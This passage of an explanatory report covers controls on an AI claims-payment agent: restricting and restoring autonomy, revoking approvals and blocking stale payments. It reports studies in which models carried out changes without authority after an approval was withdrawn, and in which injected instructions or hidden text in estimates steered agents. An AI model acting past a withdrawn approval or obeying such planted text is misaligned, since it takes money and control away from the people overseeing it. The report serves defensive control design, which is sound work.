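Restricting only the affected work avoids most of the harm of stopping the agent entirely. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes agents that repair computer networks. If an agent fails too often on one category of incident, the software lowers its autonomy for that category alone. The insurer could similarly require approval for hail claims and leave windscreen claims as they were.

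Under the table's rule for a weakened status, clerks approve one payment in five, or 1,000 a day. This takes about 83 hours of work, split among 12 clerks. At $30 an hour, the work costs $2,500 a day, an eighth of the cost of delaying every payment by a day. After the hailstorm, 15,000 estimates a day would require 3,000 approvals, and the same clerks would fall 2,000 further behind each day. The insurer needs to arrange in advance to borrow staff for a storm.

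These limits may also need exceptions. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, the agent's planning software can request extra permission and is told how much of a budget it would use. Separate software grants the permission for a limited time, and only within that budget and a fixed ceiling. With a budget, the insurer could release some urgent payments while limiting how many are treated as urgent.

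Graded limits also make authority-denial attacks less effective. If a criminal sends 50 estimates with hidden text and the agent ignores all of them, the insurer has no new reason to doubt the agent. It should block the garages involved and leave the agent's permissions unchanged. If the agent obeys even one, the insurer should act at once. Shajari similarly distinguishes a confirmed integrity failure, which calls for an immediate response, from an ambiguous observation, which needs support from a second source. A second monitor on separate equipment would provide that support, and an attacker would have to silence both monitors. Shajari hasn't tested these defences.

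A manual fallback works only if people can still do the job. *A-CPES* (2026), a framework for agents in energy systems, requires regular "unplug-the-agent" drills at its two highest levels of autonomy. The operator withdraws the agent without waiting for a fault and measures whether the staff on duty can take over in the original time. Their skills fade during long periods of smooth running, and the agent's own measurements would not reveal this decline.

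The insurer could switch off the claims agent for one morning every three months. It would probably find that 12 clerks can handle only about 1,000 payments a day, a fifth of the normal volume. It would then need to decide which customers to pay first, and people whose cars are stuck at the garage are an obvious choice. Zabolotnii's contract also requires a named person to be responsible for having the fallback ready.

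Short grace periods suit actions that somebody can undo. The table lets the agent go on making reversible payments for 24 hours after its evidence expires. If the overdue review then finds a fault, the bank must still have time to take the money back:

shortest recall period = grace period + analysis time + delivery time

Garages must accept recalls for at least 26 hours to cover the 24-hour grace period, an hour to analyse the review and an hour to tell the bank. Their agreement allows two days, which is enough. In that time the agent could make about 4,000 payments of up to $500, so up to $2 million depends on recalls working. A recall may not recover money from a thief, who can empty an account within minutes, so the bank should end the grace period at the first sign of an attack.

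The table allows no extra time when the status is unknown, because the bank can already keep paying until its last status record expires. Extra time would mainly help a thief who was blocking updates.

### Who restores the permissions?

Several proposals make it easier to reduce an agent's autonomy than to restore it. In *HAIF*, any team member can lower an AI system's autonomy without formal approval. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026), which is about agents that turn repeated tasks into fixed routines, requires a person to authorise each increase in autonomy but requires no authorisation for a decrease. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), software demotes the agent automatically when quality falls, and the agent can never promote itself. All three are designs, and they don't settle how much evidence is enough.

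In Shajari's test, by contrast, the agent regained its permissions without a new human decision when the market returned to tested conditions. That is reasonable when nobody has found a fault and the old evidence applies again. It would be reckless after a theft. The insurer could divide the decisions this way:

| Status | What restores the permissions | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened by a storm | Estimates return to the tested mix | Software |
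| Weakened by a failed claim | New evidence supports the claim | The manager responsible for the agent |
| Expired | The overdue review finds no problem in the version now running | Software |
| Suspended | The supplier finds the cause and proves the repair, and the insurer meets restart conditions like those in the October key practices | The insurer's director, after an outside assessor reports |
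| Unknown | The bank receives a fresh status | Software |

The bank should keep its own veto. The insurer loses money every day its agent is restricted, so it has a reason to declare the problem solved, but the bank bears part of the risk.

Evidence for restoring a permission is hard to gather while the agent is barred from using it. An agent restricted to payments of $500, for example, builds up no record on payments of $1,500. Shajari similarly warns that practice trading can't fully show how an agent copes with real losses or a failing broker. *A-CPES* calls for evidence from rare conditions before a promotion and gives no credit for accumulated running hours.

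The table partly avoids this problem because a weakened agent still proposes larger payments and a clerk decides on each one. If clerks reviewed 1,000 proposals a day for 30 days and found none wrong, the error rate on those payments would be below about one in 10,000, under the assumptions used earlier. This is much weaker than the supplier's claim, but it might justify raising the limit from $500 to $1,000 as a first step. The clerks should again read each estimate before seeing the agent's answer.

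### Preventing rapid switching between levels

Suppose the agent's tests cover up to 7,000 estimates a day, and the status changes to weakened whenever the number exceeds that. After a storm, the daily numbers are 7,100, 6,900, 7,050, 6,950, 7,200, 6,800, 5,900, 5,800 and 5,700. With a single threshold, the status changes six times in the first six days, so clerks would be needed to approve payments one day but not the next.

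The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for restricting an agent and restoring its permissions. The insurer could restrict the agent above 7,000 estimates and lift the restriction only after three days in a row below 6,000. The status then changes twice, on the first day and at the end of the ninth. *Eureka* (2026) uses separate thresholds to stop an AI system from switching repeatedly between two ways of organising its work when its estimates are noisy. The paper doesn't deal with permissions, but the mathematical problem is much the same.

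In this example, keeping the restrictions stable means the agent stays restricted on six days when the number of estimates is within the tested range. If clerks still approved one payment in five on those days, the work would take them about 630 hours. A wider gap between the thresholds would produce even fewer changes but take more of the clerks' time.

*HAIF* recommends waiting at least three, five or eight work cycles before promoting an AI system, depending on how high its present level is. It recommends demotion after two cycles in a row with too many errors, or immediately after a critical error. These numbers don't come from tests. Shajari also suggests waiting periods or hysteresis, mainly for recovery, but says they must not delay the response to a confirmed critical failure. The record of past changes must be stored where the agent can't edit it, or a compromised agent could shorten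 its own wait.

Slow information can make an agent's limit switch back and forth even when the thresholds are well chosen. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) warns that a late correction can sustain or enlarge the swings it was meant to damp. It proposes hysteresis for agents but says the underlying assumptions have not yet been shown to hold for them. If the bank set the agent's limit from week-old reviews, it might tighten the limit after the supplier had fixed one fault and loosen it just as the next one began. Faster reviews would help more than a wider gap between the thresholds.

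## What happens to actions already approved when the status changes?

A lower payment limit is easy to apply to the agent's next order, but earlier orders are already in the bank's queue. Suppose the queue takes five hours, so the $900 order the agent placed at 9 a.m. is still there at 2 p.m. About 1,040 orders, worth roughly $417,000, would be waiting. If the status then changes from current to weakened, about 208 of them, one in five, would need human approval they haven't received.

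### A claim that grew before payment

Bhadane and colleagues give the example of an agent that can settle claims under $5,000 by itself but needs a senior reviewer for larger ones. The agent approves a claim for $4,800, but before the money goes out, a revised estimate puts the loss at $7,200. The approval was correct when the agent gave it, and the agent still has its login and its right to make payments, so checking either one would not stop the payment.

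Their remedy is to store, with each approval, every fact and rule that the decision used. They also separate the approval from an "allowance", which is the software's permission to carry out the action now. For this claim, it works like this:

1. The software records the approval along with the $4,800 estimate, the $5,000 rule and the agent's authority, and issues an allowance.
2. The revised estimate enters the case's log. The decision used the amount, so the software cancels the allowance.
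3. The software decides again. A $7,200 claim needs senior review, so it holds the payment and sends the claim to a reviewer.
4. After the review, it checks all the requirements again and issues a new allowance.
5. Immediately before the payment, the program that holds the bank login confirms that the allowance is still current.

A change to the customer's phone number would not cancel the approval, because the decision didn't use it. If the estimate fell back to $4,800, the old approval would stay cancelled and the software would have to decide again. The method works only if the list of facts is complete and changes to those facts reach the log, so a revised estimate in an unread email would not cancel the approval.

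Simply comparing the amount with the limit just before payment would also have caught this case, as Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge. The stored facts matter more in their other example. A senior underwriter approves cover for a commercial property after reviewing three exceptions to the insurer's guidelines, and an inspector then reports a fourth. The approval is genuine and within the underwriter's authority, but it doesn't cover the fourth exception.

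### The 42-case replay

Bhadane and colleagues tested the design on 42 cases they wrote themselves, 27 with a fault and 15 without. A script replayed the events without a live agent. In 15 instances, a later change invalidated an approval. The system held 14 of the affected actions. It had validly released the other one before the case changed, but the outside effect was not yet complete. Because the action had already been released, the remedy was compensation.

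| Measure | System that never rechecks | System that rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Invalidated approvals found, of 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Harmful effects, of 23 actions that should not have gone ahead | 15 | 1 |
| Actions sent to a person, of 43 | 5 | 14 |
| Faultless cases held needlessly, of 15 | 0 | 1 |

The comparison system scored zero because Bhadane and colleagues designed it never to recheck an approval. They say an ordinary system that checked the policy at the moment of payment could have caught many of the same changes, but they didn't test one. The replay therefore shows that their design works as specified, but not that it beats the alternatives. Two of the four authors also list email addresses at Runctrl, a firm that appears to work on this kind of control.

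The figures for human review are more informative, because a firm would have to plan for the extra work. The number of actions sent to a person nearly tripled. The needless hold involved an amount that changed but stayed within the same limit. Cancelling an approval after any change would be worse. In five extra cases full of irrelevant events, that rule caused 74 repeat decisions and five needless cancellations, while tracking only the facts each decision had used caused none.

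### Can the agent notice for itself?

In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested whether agents stop when an approval is withdrawn, or a fact it depends on changes, during a task. The agents had instructions to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. When they got no signal, GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead without authority in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. When they got a factual notice of what had changed, those numbers fell to 1 and 0.

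A status tool that the agents could query helped less reliably. GPT-5.6 Sol used it after nearly every change and acted without authority only twice, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 used it after a third of the changes and acted without authority 22 times. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, often sent its change before a notice could arrive. Notices are worth sending, but the insurer also needs a check that works when the agent ignores a notice or never receives it.

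Santos-Grueiro found that two widely used agent frameworks, OpenHands and LangChain (in its approval feature), lack that check and run an approved action without rereading the approval. The paper also collects 17 security flaws that vendors of three agent products have since fixed. In five of them, an approval stayed in effect after a change that should have ended it, such as somebody rewriting a script after the user had approved it. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval had never covered.

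### Version numbers on permissions

A version number lets the bank quickly recognise an old order. In Shajari's proposal, the number goes up whenever the agent's permissions change, and each order carries the number that applied when the software authorised it. Suppose the agent's permissions are at version 41 when it places the $900 order. The weakened status then narrows those permissions and raises the number to 42. When the order reaches the front of the queue, the bank sees 41, refuses the order and asks for a new decision.

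This rule would refuse all 1,040 waiting orders. Software could reauthorise 832 of them within seconds. The other 208 need a person, and would take the clerks about 17 hours at five minutes each. The number also rises when permissions grow or change in ways unrelated to payments, such as losing access to closed claims. Separate numbers for separate permissions would avoid many of these refusals, but Shajari hasn't built them.

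A version number for the agent's permissions also doesn't reflect changes that affect only one order. In Shajari's example, a trading agent may place orders of up to $10,000, and a compliance officer clears an $8,000 order, then withdraws the clearance. The agent's limit hasn't changed, so the version number stays the same. Shajari proposes a second number for such supporting approvals, but the prototype doesn't include it.

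Software can also wrongly allow an action if it checks each fact separately. Suppose a manager approves a payment on version 7 of an estimate. The garage then submits version 8, and a second manager approves that version but later withdraws the approval. A check for a live approval finds the first manager's, and a check for an approval of the latest estimate finds the second manager's. Both checks pass, yet no live approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires all the evidence for an action to belong to the same approval.

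Shajari tested the basic version number in the simulated trading program. The software authorised an order under version 1, then the evidence behind the agent's permissions stopped applying and the number rose to 2. Shajari then sent the old order directly to a local gateway, without a queue. The gateway refused it, and the simulated broker received no calls. In a control run, where only the dashboard's colour theme changed, the order went through. The test shows that the gateway compares the numbers correctly, but not that a real broker would refuse an order it had already received.

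### Where to put the last check

The version number protects only the stretch before the last check, so the position of that check matters. Shajari compares several positions, four of which would look like this for the claims agent:

| Last check | How it works | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| When the request arrives | Software checks the order at 9 a.m. and puts it in the queue | The status changes while the order waits |
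| Just before the external call | The program that holds the bank login checks again, then sends the order | The status changes after the check but before the bank accepts |
| Inside a database transaction | One indivisible step compares the version numbers and records the payment | The status changes later, while the order is on its way to another firm |
| At the receiving provider | The bank compares the numbers as it accepts the order | The bank hasn't yet heard of the change, or the money has already left for another bank |

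A database transaction closes the gap because the database completes one step before starting a conflicting one. If a payment and a status change arrive together, either the payment goes first, under permissions that are still current, or the status change goes first and the payment fails. For this to work, the same database must control both the version number and the payment record.

The risk from the remaining gap depends on its length. Suppose a fifth of a second passes between the check and the bank's acceptance. The agent sends an order every 17 seconds, so a status change has about a 1% chance of happening while an order is in that gap. At most one payment of $2,000 would be at risk, which the insurer could accept. If the agent instead sent its orders in hourly batches and checked each one only as it joined the batch, about 208 orders could go out under outdated permissions. An attacker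 who could delay messages could lengthen either gap.

The insurer and the bank don't share a database, so they can't put the approval and the payment into one transaction. Santos-Grueiro's alternative is a reservation, a signed permission for one exact payment that works once and soon expires. The insurer issues it, and the bank marks it as used in the same step that records the payment. If the insurer withdraws its approval, the bank can still use an outstanding reservation until it expires. If a reservation lasts 30 seconds and each firm's clock is accurate to within a second, the bank could use it as late as 32 seconds after the insurer issued it, and the agent places about two orders in that time.

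In Santos-Grueiro's tests, the extra check added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds, so the delay is a poor reason to leave it out.

### Retries after a lost reply

Suppose the insurer sends the $900 order and the connection drops before the bank replies. The insurer doesn't know whether the bank has paid. Sending a new order could pay the garage twice, and the agent's status may have changed in the meantime.

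Tong, Dai and Guo (2026), in *AID-Guard*, propose that one approval should produce at most one effect, however many times the connection fails. For the claims agent, their procedure would be:

1. Each order has a unique identifier. If the bank receives the same identifier twice, it returns the first result and doesn't pay again.
2. After a lost reply, the insurer asks the bank what happened to that identifier. Until it knows, it treats the approval as used.
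3. If the bank certifies that it made no payment, it also blocks the old identifier, so that a delayed copy can't arrive later and succeed.
4. Only then may the insurer issue one replacement, which has to pass the checks that apply now.

Withdrawing the approval after the order has gone out stops later orders but doesn't cancel that one. The insurer still has to find out what happened to it.

Tong and colleagues tried this with the payment company Stripe and the email service Resend. They ran 40 sequences in which a replacement followed a closed order. With Stripe alone, they also ran 30 races between a confirmation and a cancellation and 10 recoveries from a crash. None of these tests produced a duplicate. The method needs a provider that stores identifiers and reports final results. With any other provider, the outcome of an order stays uncertain if the reply is lost, and a person has to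 resolve it. In separate tests, the strictest setting, which allowed only actions that exactly matched an approved list, reduced agents' performance on legitimate tasks by 35 to 44 percentage points.

Agent frameworks can repeat an action without any network fault. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that some resume a paused task by rerunning a step from its beginning, which repeats anything the agent did in that step before the pause. With unique identifiers, the bank would recognise the second order as a copy.

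### Cached approvals and delegated work

An old order can also pass the last check if the checking software has an outdated copy of the version number. If the bank's payment server refreshes its copy every ten minutes, it could keep accepting version 41 for up to ten minutes after the change to version 42, which would let through about 35 orders. Parakhin regards every access token as a cached copy of a permission that existed when the token was issued. In Parakhin's simulation, the agent performed 500 unauthorised actions even when the withdrawal message was sent immediately, because the message took five time steps to arrive and the agent performed 100 actions in each.

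Limiting each credential to 50 actions caps the damage from one agent, but delegation adds more credentials, each with its own limit. If the claims agent has passed work to five others with their own credentials, those five could still place a total of 250 orders, together worth $100,000 on average. The OpenID Foundation, quoted by Parakhin, describes withdrawing permissions along some chains of delegation as "largely unsolved".

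Delegated work can continue after a cancellation message. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* explains that cancellation is a request under two common protocols, MCP and A2A (which lets agents pass tasks to one another). The other agent may acknowledge the request while a queued message or prepared payment still goes ahead. The paper proposes a fence, a rule at the receiving end that rejects anything issued under the old permission.

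In a small test on one computer, with harmless stand-ins for real actions, the recipient accepted the late action in both runs that used cancellation alone and in the one run that withdrew the permission without a fence. It rejected the late action in both runs that withdrew the permission and used a fence. If one recipient can't confirm that its fence is in place, the result is "indeterminate", and waiting longer doesn't change it to success.

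Pausing for approval has a similar weakness. Khan tested five frameworks that can pause an agent before an action, and in all five, a parallel action could go ahead during the pause. The claims agent might ask a clerk to approve a payment and, at the same time, email the garage to say the money is coming. The email would go out even if the clerk refused the payment. Models rarely combined actions this way in ordinary benchmark tasks, but Khan could reliably make them do so with injected instructions.

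Other agents may also have read something the faulty agent wrote. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a smart home in which a planning agent gave an assistant a schedule with a corrupted entry. The assistant had read the entry before an alarm went off. Blocking the schedule at its source still let through 13 faulty lamp commands per run. Blocking every device command stopped those, but it also stopped ten correct commands from an unrelated agent. Zhan and colleagues' system traced which agents had read the entry and withdrew only the assistant's permission to control devices. This stopped all the faulty commands and none of the correct ones. The assistant still gave users wrong answers, because Zhan and colleagues had chosen not to protect its answers.

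In their other tests, clearing the queue would have stopped at most one of the 76 harmful actions that were still preventable when the alarm went off. Agents hadn't yet issued the other 75, which would have come from work that hadn't started. If hidden text in an estimate had changed the claims agent's notes on a garage, the insurer would likewise need to find every agent that had read those notes.

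Stopping every agent would also disrupt work that has a separate approval. Suppose an agent that looks up the prices of parts serves both motor and home insurance. When the motor claims agent is suspended, the parts-price agent should continue its work for home insurance, but it must not use the home department's permission to finish a motor order.

### After the action has taken effect

What the insurer can do about an order depends on how far it has got:

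| State of the order | Response |
|---|---|
| In the queue | Refuse it and decide again |
| Sent, but no reply | Find out what happened before sending anything else |
| Paid, and the bank can recall the money | Recheck the payment and recall it if it was wrong |
| Paid, and the bank can't recall the money | Ask the garage to return it, and otherwise bear or claim the loss |
| Personal data sent to the wrong firm | Tell the customer and ask the recipient to delete it |

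A payment made on an old permission isn't necessarily wrong. The $900 may be the right price for a repair the garage has done, and recalling it would leave an honest business short of money. The insurer should let that payment stand and record the failed control as a near miss. Conversely, a payment made while the status was current may turn out to be theft.

Bhadane and colleagues treat reversal as a separate action that needs its own authority. This matters most after a suspension, because the agent that made the doubtful payments shouldn't reverse them. A clerk should first confirm that the original payment went through. If it didn't, the reversal would take money from the garage that it never received.

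Compensation covers harm that a reversal can't undo. If the insurer wrongly recalls $900 and the garage pays a $35 bank charge as a result, sending the $900 again still leaves the garage $35 worse off. The insurer should notify the people affected even when it has nothing to pay, so that a customer whose medical report went to a stranger, for example, can at least watch for fraud.

For each payment, the record should include the version number on the order, the version number in force at the last check, and the time the bank accepted the order. It should also state whether the bank processed the payment before or after the status change, because two firms' clocks may differ by more than the time between the two events. The insurer can then tell whether the bank accepted the payment just before the change or its software should have stopped it.
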